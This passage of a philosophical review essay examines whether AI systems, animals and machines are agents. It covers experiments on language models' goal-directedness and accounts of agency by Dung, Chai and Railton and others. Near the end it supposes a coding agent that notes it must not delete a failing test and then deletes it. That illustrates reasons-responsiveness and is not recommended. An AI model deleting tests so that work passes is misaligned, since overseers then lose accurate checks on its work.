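The researchers gave eight models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI tasks with three, four or five simulated blocks. In one task, the model had to build the tallest two-block tower. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but every measurement contained random error. In another, it knew the heights and had to divide the blocks into two towers as nearly equal as possible. A third task also required it to build the towers, while one action in five went wrong at random and irrelevant passages from Wikipedia sometimes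 interrupted it. The last task combined all of these. The researchers also tested each model's component skills separately and used simulations to work out how well it would do if it used those skills fully.

Most models fell short of full marks, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash coming closest. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, remarked that it should probably measure them again, and went ahead without doing so. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, and similarly on how willing they were to rebuild a tower that kept falling down. In a test on Gemini 2.0 Flash, telling the model to "really go for it" helped, but not enough to reach full marks.

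These tests date from March and April 2025, and much stronger models have since replaced the eight tested, so the scores are mainly of historical interest. The method is still useful, although it assumes that a model tries harder on a short task than on a long one. It also measures only pursuit of the goal in the prompt. If a company has trained its model to keep answers short, a model that stops after one measurement could be pursuing that goal instead. Everitt and colleagues compare this to an animal saving its energy.

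### Looking inside the model

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the behaviour of GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model, and examined what was going on inside it. The model had to find its way through grids of up to 15 by 15 squares. They reflected and rotated the grids and swapped the start with the goal, which left each problem equally hard. None of these changes significantly affected the model's performance, which is good evidence that it was not relying on a habit such as going right.

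The researchers then added a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door, which made the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves took it closer to the key. Where two routes were equally short, it took the one with the key about two thirds of the time. The researchers suspect it had learned from text about games that keys lead to progress. The model pursued its goal flexibly when the researchers moved the walls, but, rather like the wasp of the legend, it sometimes followed a routine regardless of whether there was a door.

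To see what the model represented, the team trained a small neural network to reconstruct the grid from the language model's internal activity. This network identified about 70% of the squares correctly. It usually placed the goal and the model's own position close to where they really were, but was much less reliable about walls. On average, 58% of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid would have been correct on the reconstructed one. A model may therefore go the wrong way because it represents the grid inaccurately, rather than because it has stopped heading for the goal.

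This doesn't yet show that the model uses that map to choose its moves. Altering the internal activity in a single layer didn't change the moves. They changed only when the researchers altered every layer at once, and only at certain points in the text. Rajcic and Søgaard are sceptical of this whole approach, because different systems may pursue the same goal through entirely different internal processes. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, and found that a second program couldn't identify which task a network had learned from its weights. That is a fair reason for caution about inferring goals from weights, but it is weaker evidence against studies of a single model's activity while it runs.

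Counting how often a system mentions its goal is a weaker method, because a system can pursue a goal without writing about it. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Live Strategic Agents* (2026) examined 946 written plans by models playing the board game Risk. Gemini mentioned the final objective in 58.5% of its plans, while Claude, Kimi and GPT-5.1 did so in 3.1% or fewer. Across all the models, players gained an average of 5.2 territories on turns when they mentioned the objective and 4.1 on other turns. But Gemini mentioned winning more often as it got closer to winning, so the mentions may partly have resulted from its success.

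### Three classes of information processing

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, think that behaviour is the wrong place to start, because very different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. They sort systems into three classes by how each turns an input x into an output y:

- Class I: y = αx + noise. The system only scales its input. The factor α may change over time, but not because of the input.
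- Class II: y = T(x) + noise. The system transforms its input in a way that nobody could reverse from the output, and it may keep a trace of earlier inputs. The rule T stays the same.
- Class III: yₜ = Tₜ(xₜ) + noise, and Tₜ₊₁ = G(Tₜ, yₜ). The system's own outputs change the rule that it will apply to later inputs.

They propose that only systems in Class III can be agents, without claiming that all of them are. In their electrical examples, they fed a regular wave into each simulated component and plotted its output against its input. A simple switch with no memory gave two straight lines. A memristor, whose resistance depends on the voltages it has received in the past, gave a loop, because the same input led to different outputs depending on what had come before. The memristor retraced this loop on every cycle, which puts it in Class II. When they added a mechanism that slowly adjusted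 the memristor's sensitivity in response to its own activity, the loop drifted, which puts this version in Class III.

The plots are useful for detecting memory and adaptation, but the classes are less clear than they look. Kagan and colleagues list on/off thermostats in Class I and "Bang Bang" thermostats in Class II, although "Bang Bang" is the engineers' name for the same kind of device. The border between Classes II and III also depends on how we describe the system. Apart from the noise, every Class III system fits the formula for a deterministic machine, (s′, y) = f(s, x). If we count the current rule Tₜ as part of the state s, then f never changes, and the system seems to belong in Class II. A language model with frozen weights is similarly hard to classify. Its weights are a fixed rule, but the text so far changes how it responds to the next sentence, and we could count that text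 as part of the rule or as part of the state.

### Does every measure depend on a frame?

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* argues that such difficulties are unavoidable. It adapts Barandiaran's account of agency into four conditions and claims that each depends on a choice made by whoever applies it.

- An agent has a boundary. Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which we can count as part of the person or as part of the surroundings. Similarly, a program's random number generator could be inside the agent or outside it.
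- An agent is the source of its actions. Whether a causal model identifies a system as the source depends on which variables the model includes.
- An agent has a goal. A broken thermostat that is stuck at 20 degrees fits the goal of setting the temperature to 20 degrees. Any behaviour at all fits a goal on which every result is equally good.
- An agent adapts. A fixed table that gives different replies to different inputs is adaptive if any change of output counts, but not if only a change to the table counts.

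A reference frame is a set of such choices. The paper argues on philosophical grounds that we can measure a system's agency only relative to a frame, just as we can measure speed only relative to something else. It leaves an exact definition of frames and a proof of the claim for later work.

Rajcic and Søgaard reach a similar conclusion by asking what the mouse wants. It might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, something yellow, or just to stop being hungry. Each answer gives a different utility function and perhaps a different score. They add that a second mouse makes the problem much harder, because each animal's best move then depends on what it expects the other to do. They recommend that researchers watch how goal-directed behaviour develops in realistic simulations instead of measuring it as a property of a single system.

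The comparison with speed suggests that agency could be frame-dependent and still objective, though Kagan and colleagues reject frame-dependence because they think it would make agency a matter of perspective. A passenger may be moving at 2 km/h relative to the train and 102 km/h relative to the ground, and both figures are objective. Similarly, the mouse's score of 0.28 bits is relative to a goal and a set of options, but once we have chosen those, the score doesn't depend on anyone's opinion.

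Some frames are also worse than others. *Discovering Agents* concedes that its results depend on which variables we include, and explains that if we leave out what a system is really after, the method identifies something else as the goal. If we left out the cheese, for example, the mouse might seem to want to be on the right. That looks like a mistake due to an incomplete model, which we could correct by adding the cheese and moving it about. We can test the broken thermostat in the same way. If its goal is to keep the room at 20 degrees, we can open a window and watch it fail to respond. If its goal is only to keep giving the output it gives, that is again the sort of goal that every deterministic system achieves trivially.

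Many conclusions don't change between reasonable frames. The cat is trying to catch the bird whether or not we count its collar as part of the cat, and whether we say that it wants this bird or any bird. The rock in the pipe has no goal on any frame that requires a thing with a goal to respond to changes. The argument for frame-dependence shows that some frames will always disagree, but not that we have equally good reasons to use those frames as the others.

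Experiments help less in deciding which disturbances should count. Suppose one hospital robot can find its way around any blocked corridor but stops if a wheel sticks, while another can keep moving with a stuck wheel but waits in front of every obstacle. We can measure how well each robot copes with each problem, but which is more robust overall depends on how much weight we give each problem. A hospital can set the weights by how often each problem occurs there, but another hospital, with wider corridors and rougher floors, might rank the robots in the opposite order.

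## Whether agents differ in degree or in kind

Agency, like the robustness of the hospital robots, may have several parts and no single correct way to weigh them. People who say that a cat is more of an agent than a thermostat could mean that the cat has more of a single quantity, does better in several respects, passes a test the thermostat fails, or has something no thermostat has.

### Four ways of comparing agents

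These meanings correspond to four structures that agency might have:

- One scale: each thing has some amount of a single quantity, so we can put any two in order, as we can with weights. McCarthy treated free will in this way when he ranked cars, chess programs and humans.
- Several scales: things differ in a number of respects, and there may be no overall order. A sprinter and a weightlifter are both athletes, but it isn't obvious that either is more athletic.
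- A threshold with degrees above it: a thing has to meet some minimum to be an agent at all, and the things that meet it are agents to a greater or lesser extent. A glass either has water in it or doesn't, and some of the glasses that do are fuller than others.
- Separate kinds: some things have a property that others lack altogether. Steward's line between agents and movers is an example.

It is tempting to argue that agency must come in degrees because the things it depends on, such as memory and planning, come in degrees. That doesn't follow. A candidate's share of the vote comes in degrees, and in a two-way race nothing else decides whether she wins, but a candidate with 60% isn't more elected than one with 51%. In symbols, if x measures the ingredient and t is the threshold, then

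A(x) = 1 if x ≥ t, and A(x) = 0 if x < t.

Here x, an ingredient of agency, can take any value, but A, agency itself, can take only two. Someone who thinks that agency comes in degrees has to show that A can take more than two values, and listing ingredients that come in degrees doesn't show this.

Two things can differ in kind even when the boundary between the kinds is vague. There is no exact moment when a caterpillar in its chrysalis becomes a butterfly, yet a butterfly can fly and a caterpillar can't fly even a little. Evolution and childhood likewise produce agents by small steps, with no exact moment when an agent first appears, but this doesn't show that there is no real line between agents and other things.

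The boundary matters most for things whose status is in doubt. In *Interrogating artificial agency*, Wong points out that philosophers usually ask whether a behaviour is an action, such as a deliberate kick rather than a knee jerk, and assume they are dealing with an agent. With infants, unfamiliar animals and AI systems, we first have to ask whether the thing can act. A baby might become an agent at some stage, or it might be one from the start and gradually gain more complex ways of controlling what it does.

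### Dung's five dimensions

Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, uses several scales. He describes a system's agency profile as a point in a space with five dimensions:

- Goal-directedness: at a minimum, the system aims for certain states in many situations and keeps to them when something disturbs it, so that ascribing goals to it helps us predict it. At a higher level, it works out what each action would lead to and how good that would be.
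- Autonomy: at a minimum, the system starts behaving without anyone having to activate it. At a higher level, it relies more on what it has learned and less on what its designers or its genes supplied.
- Efficacy: the system changes the world without somebody else's help. It scores nothing if a person has to carry out whatever it suggests, a little if it acts under supervision or only in a virtual world, and a lot if it acts on the physical world alone.
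- Planning: the system makes decisions that depend on one another over a long period. Dung counts planning only if the system has learned which steps are useful for reaching later ones.
- Intentionality: the system acts for reasons. For Dung, it is enough that the system has beliefs, which it can combine with different desires and revise in the light of evidence, and that it can reflect on its reasons and endorse or reject them.

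The higher level of goal-directedness contrasts with habit. Suppose a rat has learned to press a lever for food, and experimenters then make the food nauseating to it while it is away from the lever. If the rat was pressing because it wanted the food, it will press less as soon as it returns to the lever, whereas a rat pressing out of habit will carry on. Dung cites such experiments as one way to place animals on the scale.

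Goal-directedness is also the entry condition. A robot that chose all its movements at random might start itself and knock things over without anyone's help, but Dung says it would not be an agent, because it would have no goals for its independence to serve. The other four dimensions can vary separately. On this account, one system has more agency than another, without further qualification, if it does at least as well on every dimension and better on at least one:

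Aᵢ ≥ Bᵢ for every dimension i, and Aᵢ > Bᵢ for at least one.

Dung himself gives some of the placements below, such as the cat's high autonomy. The others apply his definitions.

| | Goal-directedness | Autonomy | Efficacy | Planning | Intentionality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Minimal | Low: starts by itself but learns nothing | High: heats a real room | None | None |
| Plain chess program | High: compares the results of its moves | Low: replies by itself but learns nothing | Low: moves pieces on a screen | None: it hasn't learned to plan | None |
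| Cat | Probably high | High: gains new preferences over its life | High | Low | Uncertain |
| Adult human | High | High | High | High: plans years ahead | High |
| AI agent of 2026 | High: changes its methods when their effects change | Medium: works alone for hours, usually on a task from a person | Medium: changes real software, but little in the physical world | Medium: plans tasks that take hours | Disputed |

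The cat ranks above the thermostat, as one would expect. But the thermostat and the chess program cannot be ranked against each other overall, because the program is better at comparing results and the thermostat has more effect on the physical world. The same is true of the cat and the AI agent, because the cat is more autonomous and the AI agent plans further ahead.

Some of these results are odd. A chess program that looks twenty moves ahead scores nothing for planning if programmers wrote its search, whereas one that learned to look two moves ahead would score something. Dung also accepts that people with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only by moving their eyes, have diminished agency because they lack efficacy. By his rule, such a person no longer ranks above a cat in agency, even if she is writing a book. It seems more natural to say that she can do much less than before but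 is no less of an agent in what she does.

Dung's remarks on language models were about systems that answered a prompt and stopped. He judged that they had no autonomy, because they did nothing until someone typed, and no efficacy, because they only produced text for a person to act on. He allowed that models with additional tools might be different, and the AI agents of 2026 are. Given a task, an agent chooses its own steps, edits files and runs programs. He also thought that a chatbot that couldn't carry knowledge from one conversation to the next would be severely limited as a planner, but this limit doesn't apply to an agent that keeps notes and rereads them the next day. He suggested that the best way to predict a language model was to ascribe to it the goal of predicting text accurately, but someone watching a coding agent will predict it far better by ascribing to it the goal of fixing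 the bug. None of this settles how the agent scores on intentionality, which depends on whether it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons.

Dung recommends his account mainly for its usefulness. It gives far more information about a system than a yes or no would, and it doesn't assume that agents must be alive or conscious. But a useful profile need not measure degrees of one thing. A buyer might compare cars on speed, comfort and price without thinking that a fast, comfortable, cheap one was more of a car. Someone who thought that agency was all or nothing could accept Dung's whole table because of the entry condition. They could say that everything in the table was an agent and treat the other four columns as facts about what each agent can do.

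### Seven capacities that work together

Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, a working paper that they updated in July 2026, also place agents in a space with several dimensions. Theirs are seven capacities:

1. Representation: detecting and representing the surroundings, the system's own state and the actions available to it.
2. Goal-directedness: having or acquiring goals and using resources to pursue them.
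3. Expectation: assigning an expected value to each available action.
4. Decision-making: selecting and starting an action on the basis of those values or in some other way.
5. Planning and self-monitoring: forming and carrying out sequences of actions over time.
6. Learning: noticing when results differ from expectations, and revising the expectations.
7. Autonomy: exercising the other six more or less independently.

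Chai and Railton's examples of modest agents are a sponge larva and a robotic vacuum cleaner. The larva has only a precursor of a nervous system and can't plan, but it swims towards light, avoids threats and finds a place to settle on a coral reef. The vacuum cleaner learns a map of the room by moving around it, checks the dust from time to time and switches itself on when there is enough. A grain of sand in the current might follow the same path as the larva, but it wouldn't be using anything inside it to get there. A motion-sensitive light switch starts a response to what it detects, which Chai and Railton accept as a minimal form of agency.

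They say that the seven capacities form a connected "functional kind". The vacuum cleaner's map doesn't help it clean unless it uses the map to decide where to go, and it can't learn from a wasted trip unless it expected to find dust. When a system has all seven capacities, they work together and let it pursue a goal over time and as circumstances change. Similarly, pedals, a chain and wheels move a bicycle only when they are connected, and pedals alone don't move it even a little.

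This gives a reason that Dung's account doesn't clearly provide for treating agency as more than a convenient list. It also makes the seven dimensions less independent than they are in his account, since a system that represented nothing couldn't have expectations. Although each capacity comes in degrees, it allows for a difference in kind between systems in which the capacities work together and systems in which they don't. The sponge larva, which lacks one of the seven, shows that the boundary between the two kinds is vague.

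Chai and Railton add that clusters of systems in this space might correspond to different types of agent. Whether such clusters exist depends partly on what engineers build. They note that people still mostly set the end goals of AI agents, such as a driverless taxi's destination, while the agents form their own sub-goals and plans. Animals, by contrast, form and change some of their end goals. An AI agent can therefore combine elaborate planning with very little control over its end goals, a combination we don't find in nature. So machines might fill a gap that separates two types of agent in nature.

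The choice of dimensions also depends on their purpose. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, want to know how much oversight a system needs. They use autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality, and adapt their levels of autonomy from a scale that engineers use for self-driving cars. A chess program scores low on generality because it can do only one thing, and a regulator has good reason to care about that. A cat that catches birds and then learns to open doors becomes more general, but it is less clear that this makes it more of an agent.

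### Is there a minimum?

Symons and Abumusab (2024), in *Social Agency for Artifacts*, argue that philosophers should stop looking for a threshold for agency, such as Davidson's set of strict conditions that a thing either meets or doesn't. They think such accounts have trouble with dolphins, infants and some adults with disabilities. A small child, for example, may grab a toy on purpose without understanding what will happen next.

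Symons and Abumusab object to accounts of agency with a single threshold mainly on practical grounds, because they think such accounts hide differences in the level and kind of agency. If a Tesla crashes while driving itself, investigators have to separate the car's decisions from the driver's before they can blame anyone. Anti-lock brakes raise a similar issue on a smaller scale. When a sensor detects that a wheel is about to lock, the control module repeatedly releases and reapplies the brake, faster than the driver can notice. The driver is not morally responsible for each adjustment. Symons and Abumusab also say that a self-driving car may have a high level of agency on a motorway and a lower one in a busy city, and that it has little or no social agency. Pedestrians in Lisbon might expect a car to drive partly onto the pavement to let an ambulance pass, while pedestrians in San Francisco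 might be alarmed if it did.

The differences are real, but they don't show that agency comes in degrees. Investigators of a collapsed bridge also need to know exactly which part did what, and nobody concludes from this that the bolts were agents to some extent. The differences are in how well the driver, or the car, can do the job. A human driver will make more mistakes in the middle of an unfamiliar city than on a quiet motorway, but she is just as much an agent in both places.

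Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, reply that we do need a threshold, because we treat agents differently from things that merely resemble them. They say we rely on machines without trusting them. Someone whose cat likes pushing things off tables learns what to expect from that particular cat and stops leaving mugs out.

Their own threshold for agency is based on a model in which three things always influence an agent's actions and goals: its accessible history (what it has learned and achieved as an individual), its adaptive repertoire (the ways it can interact with its surroundings), and the surroundings themselves. The actions and goals then change all three. An agent must also be able to develop new goals while pursuing the ones it started with. For instance, some octopuses have found that they catch more prey when they hunt with certain fish,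 and may then start looking for those fish. A single-celled organism isn't an agent on this view, because its reactions seem to depend only on what sort of organism it is. The threshold doesn't require life, consciousness or human reasoning. A deterministic machine could meet it, since its present state can include a record of its past.

In 2024, van Lier and Muñoz-Gil thought that existing language models fell slightly short of agency. In one simulated town they discussed, a language model controlled characters who remembered their experiences and used them to plan each day. When one character invited nine others to a Valentine's party, those who accepted changed their plans. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil thought these characters could count as agents within the simulation. Coscientist, which used GPT-4 to design and run chemistry experiments, acted in the physical world but had only four tools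 and kept no memory between experiments. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil proposed combining the two designs, and expected that systems meeting their conditions would soon exist, perhaps before their paper came out.

A coding agent of 2026 that keeps notes on past work, writes itself new tools and uses both in later sessions seems to meet most of these conditions. People still choose its end goals, but van Lier and Muñoz-Gil can't easily exclude it for that reason, because the octopus that looks for fish is also only pursuing a new sub-goal of catching prey.

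Their threshold is harder to defend for people with severe amnesia. A man who can't form new memories may forget by noon that he made tea at eleven, and his individual history stopped growing years ago, but he certainly made the tea. Their argument from trust is also weaker than it first appears, because trust comes in degrees even among people. Parents let a new driver take the car to the shops before they let her take it across the country. An individual history may be what makes something a particular character we can get to know, but acting requires less than that.

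### Must an agent be alive?

Symons and Abumusab don't do without a minimum themselves. To show that chatbots are agents of a modest sort, they use three conditions that Barandiaran and colleagues proposed in 2009:

- Individuality: the system is distinct from its surroundings.
- Interactional asymmetry: the system is a source of activity and can adjust how it interacts with its surroundings, not merely undergo what they do to it.
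- Normativity: it regulates this activity according to some norm, so that it can do well or badly.

The wind carries both a gliding bird and a cloud, but only the bird meets the second condition, because it makes small movements that alter its path. The cloud goes wherever physical conditions take it.

For Barandiaran and colleagues, a bacterium that swam away from its food would be failing by a standard that its own survival sets. Symons and Abumusab read the conditions more generously. They say a chatbot is a distinct party to a conversation, shapes its replies by its own internal constraints, and follows norms, such as the 23 rules for ethical conversation built into a chatbot called Sparrow. The disagreement is over whether a norm counts if somebody else supplied it. If it does, there is a case for calling the thermostat an agent too, because it fails to meet the standard it was built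 for when the room gets cold.

The biologist Johannes Jaeger and colleagues argued in 2024 that only living things are agents. An organism continually has to produce and repair its own parts, so some things are good or bad for the organism itself, and its goals come from within. It also lives in what they call a large world, where it has to work out for itself which of countless features matter to its problems. They argued that an algorithm works in a small world, where someone has already defined the problem and decided what counts as relevant. If they are right, agents and algorithms differ in kind, and more computing power would not turn an algorithm into an agent.

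Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, also deny that current AI systems have even basic agency. They contrast a bacterium, which keeps adjusting to its surroundings to survive, with systems that pursue objectives their designers chose and respond to prompts without learning from what happens. But they don't rule out artificial agents in the future. They treat autonomy as a spectrum, on which a car that picks its own route has more autonomy than a remote-controlled car, and a mature human who can examine and revise her own values has more still. They combine a threshold for basic agency with a scale of autonomy, and place current AI near the bottom of that scale.

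Some of this applies better to older chatbots than to the AI agents of 2026. The coding agent that stops using a command once the command's effect has changed is adjusting to its circumstances during the task. When a test fails, the agent has to work out for itself which of several thousand files are relevant, and that is much of the job. Jaeger and colleagues could answer that it learned what tends to be relevant from text written by people who had already worked it out. That is probably true, but children also learn much of it from other people.

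It is also unclear why the source of a goal should matter so much. Evolution gave the bacterium its goals, and the bacterium had no more say in them than a robot has in its programming. People can also act against their own survival. A hunger striker judges whether her protest is succeeding by a standard unrelated to keeping herself alive, yet she is plainly acting. A defender of the biological view may reply that only a living thing has anything to sacrifice. Dung objects more generally that if agency depended on what a thing was made of, an AI system that behaved and functioned exactly like a human would still not be an agent, which he finds implausible. The biological view does identify something important, since nothing seems to be at stake for a coding agent when it fails. But that may justify caring more about the bacterium than about the coding agent without justifying the claim that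 only the bacterium acts.

### Does reflection change everything?

Other philosophers set much stricter conditions for agency. Elizabeth Anscombe proposed that an action is intentional if the person can say why she is doing it. Wong notes that on the traditional picture that grew out of this idea, only human beings are genuine agents, because only they have the faculty of reason. Wong calls it chauvinistic to require all agents to meet the conditions for healthy adult human agency.

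Christine Korsgaard and Matthew Boyle defend a subtler view, which allows that animals act. According to Korsgaard, an animal responds by instinct to what it perceives and wants, but a human can step back from a desire and ask whether it is really a reason to act. Humans must therefore decide what to count as a reason, which no other animal has to do. Boyle argues that being rational transforms how we perceive and desire, rather than giving an animal mind an extra part that supervises it.

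Suppose a cat and its owner are both hungry at eleven in the morning. If there is food in the bowl, the cat eats. The owner may decide to wait because she is meeting a friend for lunch. Even if she absent-mindedly eats a biscuit, she can say why she took it and whether she should have. For Boyle, her hunger is different in kind from the cat's, not the same hunger plus a separate ability to comment on it. If reason were a separate addition, it would be hard to explain how it could govern her desires rather than just push against them from outside. On this view, the owner acts in a different way throughout, so she isn't higher than the cat on a shared scale.

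The opposing view is that reflection is an additional ability that leaves the others largely unchanged. Dementia offers some evidence for this. A man with advanced dementia may still butter his toast, look for his glasses and pull his hand back from a hot pan, even though he can no longer explain or assess his reasons. If reflection had transformed all these abilities, we would expect them to change a good deal when he lost it. Boyle could reply that they have changed, and the man now has a damaged form of a human ability rather than a healthy form of an animal one. It is hard to think of an observation that would show which description is right.

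Dung treats reflection as the top of a single dimension, which makes it an addition in the sense that Boyle rejects. AI agents make it harder to choose between these views, because a language model learns to produce reasons from human text before it has any practical tasks, whereas people act for years before they give reasons. When an AI agent writes that it will leave a file alone because another program depends on it, that sentence may govern what the agent does next or may have no effect on it. An engineer could find out by changing the sentence partway through the task and seeing whether the agent then edited the file. If the agent's written reasons did govern its actions, and it sometimes rejected one of them after considering it, it would be doing part of what Korsgaard thinks only humans do. That would still leave open whether anything counted as a reason for the agent itself.

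### Degrees of responding to reasons

Even if only some agents respond to reasons, they may do so to different degrees. In *Reasons-responsiveness and degrees of responsibility*, Coates and Swenson (2012) start from Fischer and Ravizza's view that people must be responsive to reasons to be responsible. The requirement for reacting to reasons is easy to meet, because a person meets it if a sufficient reason would have changed what they did in just one possible situation. Many people meet it, and Coates and Swenson want to explain why some of them are more responsible than others.

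In their main example, two friends each promise to meet you at the airport and don't turn up. Marcia has been depressed and couldn't get herself off the sofa. Thomas knew that he had promised but wanted to watch one of his favourite films. Both recognised that they ought to come. Both would have left home if the building had been on fire, or if a reliable caller had offered them a million dollars to go out for an hour, so both pass the minimum. But Thomas would also have gone if he had felt slightly less lazy or if there had been something else on television. Coates and Swenson measure the difference by how similar to the actual world a possible world has to be:

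the closer the nearest world in which the same process reacts to a sufficient reason to do otherwise, the more responsible the person is.

That world is very close for Thomas but far away for Marcia, meaning it was harder for her to come.

They use a separate scale for how well people recognise reasons. Alexandra is 14 and Davis is 37, and each has robbed a shop. Both would have stopped if they had noticed security cameras, so they react to reasons about equally well. But a 14-year-old usually grasps a narrower range of moral reasons and applies them less consistently, so Alexandra is less responsible. People can also recognise some sorts of reasons better than others. A wine expert notices reasons for choosing a bottle that most of us miss, and someone who wasn't taught etiquette growing up may miss reasons that seem obvious to others.

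How well Marcia responds to reasons seems to depend more on how strong a reason she would need to get off the sofa than on how close she came to getting one. Suppose that a company was about to ring her with the offer of a million dollars, but dialled her neighbour by mistake. The world in which she gets off the sofa is then very close, but she is no better at responding to reasons than before, so closeness of worlds is not quite the right measure.

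In *Reasons-sensitivity and degrees of free will*, Kaiserman (2020) holds that an action is free to the extent that the agent was sensitive, in acting, to reasons for or against it. Kaiserman holds that free will comes in degrees, and also that some actions are free and others aren't. These claims are consistent, in the same way that some glasses can be empty while the rest are full to different extents.

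The two scales that Coates and Swenson use could apply to a deterministic machine. A coding agent might write in its notes that it must not delete a failing test, and then delete it. It would have recognised the reason to keep the test but not reacted to it. Another agent might delete the test without ever noticing that it mattered. An engineer would want to know which problem she had, because they have different remedies.

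But degrees of responsibility or free will need not be degrees of agency. Marcia is less to blame than Thomas, yet it would be strange to say that she stayed on the sofa to a lesser extent than he did. In extreme cases, however, less responsiveness to reasons does seem to mean less agency. If someone were so depressed that not even a fire would get him to move, we might begin to doubt that staying put was something he did at all.

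### More of an agent, or just better at it?

An improvement to a system can have three effects. The system becomes a more capable agent if it gets better results at what it was already doing. It becomes more of an agent, in the most plausible sense, if more of what it does depends on its goals and on how it represents its circumstances. It becomes a different kind of agent if it gains an important new type of ability, such as the ability to judge its own goals.

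Robustness mostly makes an agent more capable without making it more of an agent. If a hospital gives its robot stronger wheels, more of the medicine arrives, but the robot chooses its routes as before. Similarly, a chess program that looks twenty moves ahead beats much better opponents than one that looks two moves ahead, but both choose their moves by comparing the consequences. An agent does need some robustness. If the slightest bump permanently sent the robot off course, there would be little reason to say that it was heading for the ward. But the marble that always returns to the bottom of its bowl is very robust and isn't an agent. The measures of goal-directed behaviour described earlier don't separate these effects, because a higher score may reflect more skill or simply more evidence.

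Flexibility is a better candidate for what makes something more of an agent. Suppose the hospital's first robot reached the ward by following a painted line, and would have followed the line wherever it led. Its replacement has a map and knows which corridors are closed, so its turns depend on where the ward is. This flexibility can be a matter of degree, since the map might cover one corridor, one floor or the whole building. The degrees needn't form a single scale, though, because a robot might be flexible about its route and rigid about its timetable. Not every new skill makes something more of an agent. A coding agent that learns a tenth programming language can do more, but it was already choosing its steps for the sake of its goal.

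A heating controller doesn't become any more of an agent when a timetable switches it from one goal to another. But a robot that could ask whether delivering medicines was worth doing, and stop because it concluded that it wasn't, would be a different kind of agent from one that only chose routes. This is the easiest part of Korsgaard's view to accept, because it doesn't require agreeing with Boyle that reflection transforms everything else. The boundary between agents that can question their goals and those that can't may well be vague, since children don't begin to question theirs on any particular day.

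Unpredictability does none of these things by itself, though it can make an agent more capable when an opponent is trying to guess its next move, as in matching pennies. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil say that we can predict roughly what a given type of agent will do but never exactly what an individual will do, because each has its own history. That may be true of every agent we know, but learning an agent's history doesn't make it less of an agent, just as List is no less of one because his friends know what he drinks. Even if agents differ in kind from movers, as Steward thinks, we couldn't tell them apart by looking for unpredictable behaviour. If an engineer replaced the robot's route planner with a pair of dice, nobody could predict where it would go next, but it would be less of an agent than before because its turns would no longer depend on where the ward was.
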